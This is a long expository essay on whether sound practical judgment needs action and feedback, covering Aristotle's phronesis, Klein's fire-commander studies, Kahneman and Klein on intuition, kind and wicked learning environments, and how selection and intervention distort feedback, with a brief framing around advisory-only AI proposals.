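# Whether sound practical judgment requires acting in the world and learning from feedback

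## What practical judgment is and why it is thought to need experience

Practical judgment is the ability to decide well what to do in particular, uncertain situations that no rule settles. A doctor needs it to choose between two treatments that the guidelines both permit, and a manager needs it to decide whether to talk to a good employee about a bad month or be patient. People usually credit this ability to experience, in which someone acts, sees what follows, and does better next time. Aristotle gave the classic argument for the connection, and psychologists have since studied it in working experts. It is less clear which part of experience improves judgment, and in particular whether people have to act themselves or could learn as much from a good record of what others did.

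In July 2008 four firefighters entered the ground floor of a house with a fire in its basement to open the windows. According to NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety, several of them told each other on the way out that the floor was spongy. The floor collapsed as the last of them approached the door, and he died. Suppose someone had relayed the remark about the floor to two people outside and asked them what the crew should do. One is a commander with twenty years' experience of fires. The other is an adviser who has read every manual and accident report but has never attended a fire. Both know that a fire underneath weakens a floor, and the adviser may know the figures better. But the commander may know what crews mean by "spongy", how much they tend to leave out of a hurried message, and how this fire compares with others at the same stage.

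Most people, firefighters included, would rather hear from an experienced commander than a well-read outsider. Norris, a veteran of 17 years, writes in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fireground* that broad experience makes an effective commander, and that degrees and completed seminars do not necessarily do so. This is one officer's opinion, but there is better evidence on how experienced commanders decide. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about 156 points in past incidents at which they could have chosen differently. In over 80% of these, the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew the usual response. Under 12% showed any sign that the commander had compared options. These figures rely on the commanders' memories. Because all the commanders were experienced,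 the figures also do not show how much worse a well-read outsider would have done.

People often use "experience" to cover several things that are worth distinguishing. Acting, or intervening, means setting some feature of the world oneself rather than observing the value it happens to take. Opening a window in a burning house is acting, while watching the smoke is observing. Feedback is information about how things turned out that someone can compare with what they judged or did. Stakes are what the person judging personally gains or loses from the outcome.

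The question also bears on some proposals about artificial intelligence. Tool AI analyses, predicts or advises when asked and does not pursue its own goals in the world. An oracle answers questions and takes no other action. In a tool-only period, developers would build only tool AI for a time, and people would do the acting. The long reflection is a related proposal for a period in which humanity works out its values before it takes irreversible steps. In a tool-only period, people would rely on systems in much the same position as the well-read adviser. If that position prevents good judgment, the advice will be poor in cases that rules don't settle, which is where people need it most.

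### Aristotle's argument from particulars

Aristotle's word for excellence in practical judgment is *phronesis*, which English translators call "practical wisdom" or "prudence". It includes judgment about which ends are worth pursuing as well as skill in reaching them. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes it from the wisdom of philosophers such as Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to their own advantage. He argues in five steps, over two short chapters, that *phronesis* needs experience.

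1. The work of practical wisdom is above all to deliberate well, and people deliberate only about goods that they can bring about by action.
2. Action always concerns particulars, so practical wisdom must grasp particulars as well as universals.
3. Particulars become familiar through experience.
4. Experience takes a length of time, which a young person has not had.
5. A young person therefore cannot yet be practically wise, but can be a good mathematician, because the objects of mathematics exist by abstraction.

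Aristotle uses the contrast with mathematics to support his view. He treats it as a familiar fact that young people can be brilliant at geometry but that nobody thinks a young person can be prudent. He then explains this fact by appealing to particulars.

His examples show what he means by a particular. Someone who knows that white meat is healthy, but not which meats are white, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is healthy has a better chance. Similarly, a person can go wrong about water by not knowing that heavy water is bad, or by not knowing that the water in front of him is heavy. In the case of the fire, the adviser knows the universal, that floors give way when a fire has burned them from below, but the crew needed to know the particular, that this floor was about to give way.

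Kant's later definition of judgment includes a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* describes judgment as the faculty for thinking the particular under the universal. This helps to explain why more rules would not remove the need for judgment. A manual could add a rule for telling when a floor is spongy, but someone would still have to see that the rule applied to this floor.

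The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the examples support unevenly. One can read in a book that chicken is a white meat. This is more specific than the statement about white meat, but it is still a general statement about a kind, and the adviser can learn many such statements by reading. No book contains the last step, from the kind to the particular thing in front of one. Aristotle says that this last particular is an object of perception, and he compares grasping it to seeing that a figure is a triangle. So the argument gives a good reason to think that a judge must have met many cases, closely enough to recognise the next one. It does not yet give a reason to think that the judge must have acted in them, since one can also perceive a thing by watching.

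Aristotle himself accepts that one person can benefit from another's experience. He advises his readers to heed the unproved sayings of older and experienced people no less than demonstrations, because, as he puts it, experience has given them an eye. But he has in mind an experienced adviser and a less experienced listener. The well-read adviser at the fire has less experience than the listener, and can claim Aristotle's support only to the extent that reading passes on some of the eye as well as the sayings.

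### What experience supplies and what habit supplies

Practical wisdom also involves having the right ends, since a person can know a great deal about particulars and still want the wrong things. Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that Aristotle traces the two to different sources. People learn to grasp particulars through experience (*empeiria*), and they need that grasp to size up a situation and find means that will work in it. They acquire the right ends through habit. By doing the right sort of thing from early on, and getting used to feeling the right way about it, they come to see what makes a noble action worth choosing.

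Her textual argument starts with the passage where Aristotle says that young people are poor listeners to lectures on politics. He gives two reasons, joined by a phrase that usually marks a new point. The young lack experience of the actions of life, which such lectures are about, and they follow their passions, so they would not act on what they learned. People normally gain experience as they age, but they do not reliably stop following their passions, and Aristotle says that people who are young only in character also have this fault.

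The best evidence comes from soldiers, because some have experience without a good upbringing and others have the reverse. Professional soldiers have seen many false alarms and can tell which dangers are not real. They also handle their weapons better and look braver. Yet when the danger is real and they are outnumbered, they are the first to run. Citizen soldiers with little experience and a good upbringing stay and die at their posts, as Aristotle says happened at the temple of Hermes. The professionals fear death more than disgrace, and more fighting does not correct this. However, the citizens often need orders from someone more experienced to win.

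John McDowell and Iakovos Vasiliou read Aristotle differently. On their reading, practical wisdom gets its content from a good upbringing, which leaves little for experience to add. Jimenez accepts that habituation teaches people something and is more than drill. But she objects that if experience is only part of a good upbringing, it is hard to describe the professional soldier, who clearly has experience without a good upbringing. Her objection seems right, at least for the passages on courage.

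If Jimenez is right, the common view that judgment requires action because it requires experience needs some adjustment. On her reading, habituation is the part of Aristotle's account that most clearly requires action, since one acquires a habit by doing the thing. It is less clear that experience requires action. In the passages on knowledge that she collects, experience grows out of perception and memory, and many memories of the same thing make up a single experience. One of Aristotle's examples is astronomy, where experience supplies the starting points of the science even though astronomers only observe the stars. Jimenez holds that Aristotle uses the word "experience" in a continuous sense across his works. It seems to follow, though she does not say so, that experience in this sense need not come from acting. Still, the soldiers and sailors in Aristotle's examples got their experience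 by fighting and sailing, and practical experience may be harder to get by watching than astronomical experience is.

Experience also gives people conviction, which a well-read adviser may lack. Aristotle remarks that young people have no conviction about subjects that rest on experience and merely use the proper language. Elsewhere he says that people who have just begun to learn a science can string its phrases together but do not yet know it, because it has to become part of them, and that takes time. Jimenez thinks this conviction steadies people's decisions, so that neither appetite nor a bad argument easily changes them. An adviser without it might give the right answer about the floor and then drop it as soon as someone objected. This failing is different from not knowing the answer, and testers would miss it if they asked each question only once.

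### Wisdom as an expert skill

The best-developed modern version of the view replaces Aristotle's general appeal to experience with findings about how experts learn. Swartwood (2013), in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, argues that practical wisdom is the same kind of achievement as the decision-making skill of an expert firefighter or military tactician, except that its subject matter is how to live, all things considered.

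The argument begins with the idea of understanding how to conduct oneself. A person has this understanding in some area if she can tell, reliably and without depending on luck, which features of a situation call for which response. Where fear, fatigue or temptation would get in the way, she must also be able to tell how to overcome them. Wisdom is understanding of this sort applied to life as a whole. Life is an area where many factors interact and time is short, and where carrying out a decision is often as hard as making it. Research on experts suggests that in areas of this kind, people who decide well do so by means of five abilities:

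- intuitive ability, which lets them see quickly and without effort what to do (the model that Klein and colleagues built from their interviews explains this as recognition of stored patterns);
- deliberative ability, for testing an intuition or for working out an answer when the case is too new to prompt one;
- meta-cognitive ability, for telling when to trust intuition and when to stop and think;
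- self-regulative ability, for managing their own feelings, motives and surroundings so that they actually do what they have decided;
- self-cultivation ability, for arranging practice and reflection so that the other abilities improve over the years.

Wisdom is understanding how to conduct oneself in an area of this kind, so Swartwood concludes that in real people it will almost certainly consist of the same five abilities. It follows that people acquire it as they acquire other expert skills, through deliberate practice with feedback on the quality of their decisions.

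An obvious objection comes from Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom from craft. A boatbuilder takes the goal of a good boat as given and looks for the means, whereas a wise person must also work out what the goal amounts to. Swartwood replies that experts do this too. A fire commander has to decide what fighting a particular fire well would involve, weighing the safety of the crew against the safety of the residents and the value of the property. In the same way, a woman who learns that her dying brother's wife has been unfaithful has to decide what being kind would involve. This answers that version of the objection, but Swartwood grants that another difference remains. An expert firefighter could use her skill to set destructive fires, while nobody can use wisdom for bad ends and still be wise. He attributes this to the wider range of goals that wisdom takes into account. But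 the same problem arose with the professional soldier. Practice with feedback on fires makes someone better at controlling fire for good or bad ends, and it is not obvious what kind of feedback would correct the ends. Swartwood mentions a related objection from the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, that no adequate feedback exists on decisions about how to live, but does not answer it in the paper.

Two details of the model favour the adviser. First, self-regulative ability matters only where the person who makes a decision finds it hard to carry out. Swartwood's own exception is chess, where a player who has found a good move has no trouble making it. An adviser who hands the decision over to someone else is in much the same position, and can perhaps do with four abilities where the commander needs five. The adviser still has to know what frightened and tired people can carry out, but that is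 knowledge about other people. Second, the experts in Swartwood's account learn partly by reflecting on other people's performance. He also counts the discovery that one's decisions do not fit together as feedback. This is a wider use of the word than the one adopted here, and a person can make that discovery without acting in the world.

### What "requires" could mean

The claim that practical judgment requires acting could mean at least three things, and evidence about one may not bear on the others.

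On a causal reading, the claim is that human beings happen to acquire judgment by acting and seeing the results. Swartwood's argument supports a claim of about this strength, since he calls it a contingent fact that people need the five abilities and allows that evolution could change it. Such a claim may be true of nearly everyone without being good evidence about other kinds of learner. A fire commander might attend a hundred serious fires in a career, while a reader might have good records of fifty thousand. The reader learns less from each fire but has far more of them, and only a test could show how the two compare.

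On an informational reading of the claim that judgment needs experience, some knowledge exists only because someone acted. Nobody could know how a basement fire behaves when a crew opens the windows upstairs until some crew had opened them. This holds for any learner, human or machine, however much it passively observes. But the person who acts need not be the person who judges. Once a crew has opened the windows and written down what happened, a reader can learn the result without taking the risk. An accident report may describe a floor as "spongy", but it is doubtful that the report preserves enough for a reader to recognise such a floor next time, and here the commander's advantage looks most secure.

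On a constitutive reading, nothing counts as practical judgment unless the judge acts and is accountable for the action. Aristotle gives this reading some support when he compares practical wisdom with what his translator calls discernment. Both concern the same matters, but practical wisdom issues commands, since its end is what one ought to do, while discernment "only judges" what someone else says about those matters. An oracle would fit his description of discernment fairly well, and on the constitutive reading it could never have practical wisdom, however good its answers were.

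The constitutive reading is the hardest of the three to dispute, but for most purposes it matters least. It makes no claim about the quality of advice, so no experiment on that quality could refute it. Aristotle describes discernment as judging soundly, so an adviser who has only discernment may still be right about the floor. Oddly, on a strict version of the reading, a commander who retires and advises her successors by phone no longer exercises practical judgment, because she neither gives orders nor is responsible for them, even though her knowledge has not changed. The reading does capture the fact that somebody has to give the order to leave the building and remains responsible for doing so, even with good advice.

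### Acting, feedback and stakes come apart

Evidence can help answer the questions that the causal and informational readings raise, but the fire commander's case provides little of it. She acts, sees the results, and risks her crew's lives and her own reputation, so if her judgment improves over twenty years, any of these could be the reason. Other occupations involve some of these factors without the others, which makes their effects easier to distinguish.

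| Judge | Acts on the outcome? | Gets feedback? | Has stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire commander | Yes | Yes, often within minutes | Yes |
| Weather forecaster | No | Yes, daily | Some, mostly reputation |
| Official whose results nobody measures | Yes | No | Few |
| Roulette player | No, since the bet does not move the ball | Yes, but it does not help with the next spin | Yes |
| Well-read adviser | No | No | Few |

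The entries are rough. A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy, for example, has more at stake than one on a fixed salary. But the forecaster still shows that a person can compare judgments with outcomes every day without influencing them. The official, by contrast, may run job-training schemes for thirty years without ever learning which of them helped anyone, so calling him experienced can only mean that he has acted often. The roulette player bets on every spin and sees every result immediately, but after ten thousand spins he is no better at predicting the next one, because a fair wheel has no pattern to learn.

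The adviser's row is the one that matters for a tool-only period. It has a "no" under acting because the adviser's role excludes acting, and a rule that confined AI to advice would keep that "no" in place. The "no" under feedback is there only because nobody tells the adviser what happened to the crew, and a fire service that wanted better advice could start doing so after the next fire.

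## How feedback turns experience into good judgment, and when it fails to

If the fire service starts telling its adviser how each fire ended, any improvement in the adviser's judgment will depend on what there is to learn about fires and whether the reports show it. Psychologists have found out a lot about both by studying people who learn on the job, starting with fire commanders.

### How a commander knows what to do

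Klein and colleagues used their interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model. It starts with patterns learned from experience. A commander who has attended hundreds of house fires rarely thinks of any one of them when she arrives at the next, because they have merged into a general idea of how house fires look and develop. Cues at the scene, such as the colour of the smoke, bring the right pattern to mind. According to Klein (2008), the pattern includes which cues matter most, what should happen next, which goals are realistic, and what people usually do in this kind of situation. The commander then imagines taking the usual action at this fire. She orders it if she expects it to work, adapts it if she expects it to almost work, and otherwise considers the next most typical action. Because fires grow exponentially, giving a workable order immediately is usually better than spending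 five minutes finding a better one.

One commander in the interviews had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the supports of a sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it straps on from the front, and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and realised that this would endanger both her and his crew. The second standard device, a strap, had the same fault, and he could not think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can go on from behind, and he sent for it. All this took less than a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit sturdy people in heavy coats, and the woman slipped through, falling into the arms of a second crew who had raised a ladder from below. The commander realised only afterwards that he should have tied a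 plain rope to her wrists. Imagining a plan reveals only the problems the commander remembers to consider, and he had not considered whether the belt would fit her.

People also use these patterns to notice when something is wrong. In another case, a firefighter led his men into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water did less than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, sound and the water's effect didn't match an ordinary house fire. An adviser who knew that basement fires weaken floors could still fail to find the quiet surprising, because manuals don't usually describe how loud a normal fire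 is.

The interviews also cover a fire in a plastics factory, where firefighters on the roof reported that part of it felt spongy. The commander climbed up to check, since any roof can feel spongy to people without much experience. This roof was spongy, and he ordered his men off it. Klein and colleagues think that nobody can describe the feeling, and that people learn it only by walking on solid roofs and spongy ones. If so, even an expert who hears the word over a radio has to guess what it means. But the expert learned what the adviser lacks by walking on roofs, so a building inspector who had never fought a fire could presumably learn it too.

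Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide but did not assess whether the decisions were correct. The best evidence that the first option is usually a good one comes from chess, where the quality of a move is easier to judge. Klein and three co-authors found in 1995 that the first moves players thought of were much better than chance, and another team later replicated the result. Something similar is probably true of experienced commanders, but the interviews can't establish it.

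### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that confident professionals are often wrong. When he and Klein decided to write about intuition together, they expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue brings back a memory that supplies the answer. So the situation must contain something to recognise, and the person must have had a chance to learn it.

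They call the first condition validity. An environment is valid if cues that someone could in principle identify have a stable relationship to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. There are very probably early signs that a building is about to collapse, but there are probably no public signs that a stock is about to rise, because traders would already have bid up the price. A valid environment can still be uncertain. In poker, which is valid, a good player reliably finds the better bets but still loses many of them.

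The second condition is prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. During a long wait, other causes intervene and people forget what they noticed at the time. Almost anyone can also read a vague result as a success. Kahneman and Klein mention finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who often get good feedback on their short-term judgments. But feedback on their long-term failures is late, rare and ambiguous, and Kahneman thinks this leaves them overconfident.

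One condition can hold while the other fails. The roulette player gets perfect feedback, but the wheel has no pattern to learn. A fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding obeys the same physics as any other, but firefighters had no earlier chance to learn what it would do. The interviewed officers who fought a fire at an oil pumping station for nearly a week were in a similar position, and Klein and colleagues did not consider them experts on that kind of fire. The officers compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, usually in groups, versus 10 of 134 in all the other incidents, and they eventually brought in consultants.

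Neither condition requires the learner to act. The second requires practice, but people can practise making judgments without acting on them. In a 1992 review summarised by Kahneman and Klein, James Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and several other groups. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Several groups on the first list only inspect things and report on them, while admissions officers, personnel selectors and court judges regularly decide what happens to people. If acting made the difference, we would expect something closer to the opposite pattern. However, Shanteau also noticed that experts do better when the things they judge don't change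 much, and grain changes less than defendants do. The lists can't show that acting is useless, but they make it hard to believe that acting is enough to produce good judgment.

Kahneman and Klein suppose that even the commanders drew some of their patterns from the many fires they had imagined over years of thinking and talking about firefighting. One officer in the interviews freed an unconscious driver by pushing the roof off the car, while his crew were calling for the hydraulic cutters. He had once discussed lifting a victim out, and he ran through the rescue in his head at least twice before giving the order.

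Sometimes people can even write down knowledge that experts can't at first put into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular infants and identified a set of cues from their answers. Some were missing from the medical and nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses from another hospital and used them to create a course for new staff. According to Kahneman and Klein, the course spread widely through the profession. This suggests that this kind of knowledge can be shared more easily than the spongy roof example implies, though it doesn't show that the students became as good as the nurses who supplied the cues.

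Kahneman and Klein also agree that people cannot tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. A wrong intuition feels much like a right one, and confidence depends more on the consistency of the available information than on its quality. They therefore advise deciding whether to trust a judgment by looking at how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it. One can ask both questions about an adviser who has never acted, and one still has to ask them about a commander with years of service.

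### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback even when it is quick, clear and plentiful. The standard example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before other doctors could. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. He did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them with typhoid, so his forecasts were always right and seemed to confirm his belief.

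The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and links each outcome to the relevant judgment or action. The physician seems to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because his forecasts had a very stable relationship to what happened next and he soon got indisputable feedback. But patients fell ill because he had infected them with his hands, and he took their illness as evidence that he could diagnose from tongues. If he had made the same forecasts without touching anyone, he would soon have found out how good they were.

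*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the cases someone learns from with the cases in which she later applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match or differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. They can differ systematically because some cases never reached the learner, the population has since changed, or something about the learning cases altered their outcomes. In one example, a personnel manager uses a selection test that has worked well in the past. The local university then lowers its admission standards and the strongest candidates disappear from the pool, but the manager doesn't know this and carries on as before.

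More data will often correct a difference due to chance, but it may do nothing about a systematic one. Suppose a commander has fought a hundred fires and seen soft floors both hold and collapse, while a reader has records of fifty thousand fires, all of them accident reports. The reports will describe many soft floors that collapsed and hardly any that held, since a floor that holds does not cause an accident. The reader will come to think that soft floors nearly always collapse, and another fifty thousand such reports will only make him more certain.

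People can also build kind environments on purpose. Hogarth and Soyer took probability problems that people typically get wrong and let participants experience simulated outcomes, one after another. Their answers became quite accurate. Participants only needed to see an unfiltered run of results, without changing anything in the world. But someone must already understand a process well enough to simulate it, which is easier for a game of chance than for a house fire.

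### Why long practice is not enough

Years of experience can be a poor measure of judgment because they often provide little usable feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) reviews a large literature on this problem. Early studies found that practising clinical psychologists made no better diagnoses than psychology students, and later reviews reached similar conclusions. One likely reason is that clinical psychologists may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition. Emergency doctors see how patients are doing shortly after treatment but not a year later, and the patients who do come back are not a typical selection. A doctor could work in emergency medicine for twenty years and get very little feedback on some of the judgments she makes daily.

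Doctors, nurses and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor, for example, may be expert on accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Asking whether doctors in general improve with years in practice is therefore not very informative, since a doctor may improve only at the judgments on which she gets feedback, and may not notice which those are.

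Larrick and Feiler give reasons for caution about the popular claim that expertise takes ten years or 10,000 hours, although the figure does appear in chess, music and medicine. Researchers arrived at it by counting back the hours of people who had become experts, so it leaves out those who practiced as long without becoming experts. Some chess players have reached grandmaster level in 3,000 hours. People who repeat what they can already do also soon stop improving. Nearly all drivers with thousands of hours of experience are competent, but almost none could race at Indianapolis. Further improvement seems to require deliberate practice on new, harder tasks, with prompt feedback on each.

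Whole professions can go wrong in the same way as individuals. Doctors had centuries of practice at bloodletting. Presumably many patients recovered, as patients often do, and each recovery looked like a success for the treatment.

Good feedback can also have no effect. In the mid-1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could tell how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. Perhaps a statistic about a whole group seems too remote from the person being assessed, whereas a fire commander who aims water at the wrong place sees that particular fire keep burning.

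In an experiment described by Larrick and Feiler, Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman gave doctors a photograph of a skin complaint, a written list of all the features visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors made more accurate diagnoses if they read the list before they looked. Family doctors and dermatologists were more accurate with the photograph alone than with the list, whether or not the photograph followed it. So some of what the experienced doctors knew depended on seeing, and even a complete and accurate written record interfered with their use of it. But a photograph is also a record, and the experts did not need to have met or treated the patient as long as the record preserved what they were used to looking at.

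### Formulas that have never met a patient

Formulas are the extreme case of judgment without action. Researchers have compared them with experienced people for seventy years. They call it clinical prediction when a person combines the information in her head, and mechanical prediction when a formula or fixed rule combines it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two. Most of the human judges were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes they predicted ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

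Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2000, with a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas had a large advantage in diagnosing throat infections and in predicting suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays, among other tasks.

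Much of the explanation is that people often give different answers when shown the same case twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out the weights that best reproduced that clinician's own judgments, then used the resulting formula to classify new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights to every case.

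Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that clinicians are inept. Most of the tasks in the studies were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. The studies contain no clear cases of clinicians missing a strong cue. People generally find strong cues if they get enough prompt feedback. Formulas do better when cues are weak, because statistics can detect a weak cue and a formula applies it every time. They also do better in very predictable settings, such as airport trains, where people fail because their attention lapses.

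Formulas did at least as well as clinicians in 128 of the 136 studies, even though a formula has never treated anyone and has no reputation to lose. Statisticians chose the weights to fit the recorded outcomes of earlier patients. These results suggest fairly strongly that judgment of this kind needs feedback but not action. However, they concern prediction, and a clinician also has to choose a treatment. A formula that predicts who will attempt suicide under the usual care may not show which care would prevent it, because that depends on what happens when somebody intervenes.

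Practitioners can reasonably reply that a formula needs a list of variables that there is good reason to trust, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and fairly stable conditions. Experts often have to supply the list of variables. No statistician could have put the neonatal nurses' cues into a formula before the nurses had noticed them. Experts may also be the first to see that a case does not belong with the others. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein added that telling whether a checklist item applies in a complex setting takes expertise. Kahneman answered that people need checklists most in uncertain settings, because a checklist can at least restrain their overconfidence.

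The reply does show that experienced people should help build formulas and monitor them. It gives less support to letting experts overrule a formula whenever a case seems unusual to them. The clinicians in Meehl's studies were free to use information the formulas lacked to handle exceptions, and they still did worse than the formulas almost every time. Monitoring is also difficult because, as Kahneman and Klein note, people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions.

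### How acting hides its own results

The typhoid doctor spoiled his feedback by causing the outcome he had predicted. More often, people who act on their judgments spoil their feedback because their actions determine which outcomes they see. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described this problem in 1978, and hiring is still the clearest example. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers learn how the people they hired turned out but seldom learn about those they rejected.

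Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of them would do well. The manager has no skill at choosing, so she is in effect hiring at random. On average, 14 of her 20 hires would do well without help. The firm then gives its new staff extra training, which helps half of the other six do well too.

| | Would do well without help | Would do badly without help | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
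| 20 hired | 14 | 6 | 17 do well, after training |
| 80 rejected | 56 | 24 | Nothing |

The manager sees that 17 of her 20 choices, or 85%, were good ones, and she will naturally conclude that she is a good judge of people. To test this, she would need to know how the 80 people she rejected would have done, which she never sees. Of those, 56 would have done well, which is the same 70% as among her hires before the training.

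Her feedback would hardly change if she chose worse than chance. Suppose she is drawn to smooth talkers, who are rather bad at the job, and only 12 of her 20 choices would have done well without training. Training rescues four of the other eight, so she sees 16 successes out of 20. Choosing at random would have served the firm better, but with an 80% success rate she could go on like this for thirty years. Interviewing the candidates may make her more confident without improving her choices. In two studies of people responsible for hiring, Kausel (2016) found that those who received information from an interview were more overconfident than those who saw only test scores.

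An adviser that hires nobody still has this problem if the manager follows its recommendations, because the people it advised against will not get the job and it will never learn how they would have done. A formula based on the firm's files has the same problem, since the files contain only the people the firm hired. A bank's records have a similar gap, because an applicant who didn't get a loan can't repay it or default. The problem arises when a judgment affects which outcomes anyone can observe, and it makes little difference whether the person judging is also the one acting. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect whether it rains. The manager could fill the gap by hiring a few people whom she or her adviser would have turned down, or by finding out how the rejected applicants did at other firms. The first option requires her to act, while the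 second requires only a record, although other employers had to act to produce it.

Shopkeepers hide results from themselves in a less obvious way, by selling out. An owner with stock left over knows exactly how much customers wanted, but one who sells out knows only that they wanted at least that much. Suppose weekly demand runs at 80, 100 and 120, an average of 100, and he stocks 100 each week. He sells 80, 100 and 100, an average of about 93. If he mistakes sales for demand and stocks 93 from then on, his average sales will fall to about 89 under the same pattern of demand. In experiments by Feiler, Tong and Larrick, people in this position underestimated demand even after they were trained in the basic principles and offered money for accuracy. An assistant who counted the customers leaving empty-handed would know the demand better than the owner, despite never having ordered any stock.

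### Bad luck that nobody corrects, and good luck that looks like skill

Acting can also distort what people learn. Someone who tries an option and gets a bad result tends to avoid it afterwards, and so gets no more evidence about it. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who abandon a new process because its immediate effects were bad, and never try it again.

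Suppose an old process works in half of all months and a new one works in 60%, independently from month to month. Many managers try the new one, and each drops it for good as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. In the first month, 40% of them drop it. The chance that a manager eventually drops it is the monthly chance of failure divided by the chance of success, 0.4/0.6, so two-thirds of them reject the better process. If the new process instead works in only 40% of months, some managers will have a lucky start and think well of it, but they will keep using it until its failures outnumber its successes, so all of them will eventually drop it. This rule therefore always corrects too high an opinion of the new process but often leaves too low an opinion in place, because managers who drop the process see no more of its results.

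In this case, a good record is a better guide than first-hand experience. Someone who collected only the first month's results from several hundred managers would find a success rate close to 60%, and so would learn what most of the managers had got wrong by acting sensibly on what they saw.

Good luck misleads people as well. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person could have known at the time. If 80 executives each make three bets with even odds, about ten will win all three. In the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that some leaders become known for great successes merely because they took chances that reasonable people would have refused. Hindsight then strengthens both their own and other people's trust in their gut feelings. An organisation that promotes on results may therefore fill its top posts with people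 who gambled and were lucky.

The bias does most harm when a bad decision usually turns out well. Suppose a commander is too willing to send crews across weakened floors, and each such order carries a 5% chance of a collapse. After ten of these orders, about 60% of commanders with this habit will not have seen a single collapse. They got immediate, clear feedback, and all ten times it gave them reason to think the order was safe. An accurate record of a thousand such orders would show about fifty collapses. But the record would have to include the times the floor held, which crews have no obvious reason to report.

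## What a judge can learn by acting that it cannot learn by watching

Even a complete record of orders to cross weakened floors could mislead, because commanders don't pick floors at random. If they send crews only across the ones that seem firm, the record will make weakened floors in general look safer than they are. To find out about the others, someone would have to put weight on them. So people may be unable to learn some facts about causes without intervening. Acting may also matter because it puts people in situations created by their own mistakes, which someone who only studies experts may never see.

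### Observing a treatment and giving one

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of them mild cases and half severe. Its doctors gave a drug to some patients and not to others.

| | Received the drug | Survived | Did not receive it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 190 (95%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
| Severe | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 1,000 | 820 (82%) |

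If the patients within each group are otherwise alike, the drug raises survival by 5 percentage points in mild cases and by 10 in severe ones. Yet the patients who received it did worse overall, because the doctors gave it mostly to people who were already more likely to die. Someone who saw only the bottom row would probably make the mistake of advising against the drug.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. The probability that a patient survives, given that we observe her receiving the drug, is 67%. The probability that she survives if we intervene to give her the drug, which Pearl writes as P(survives | do(drug)), can be different. *Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) explains the idea with a cough. Bronchitis causes coughing, and coughing causes insomnia. If we learn that Jim has no cough, we should think he is less likely to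 have bronchitis. If we stop his cough with a suppressant, he will probably sleep better, but we learn nothing about whether he has bronchitis. Pearl draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and represents an intervention by deleting every arrow into the variable that was set. In the hospital example, he would delete the arrow from severity to treatment and keep the arrows from severity and treatment to survival.

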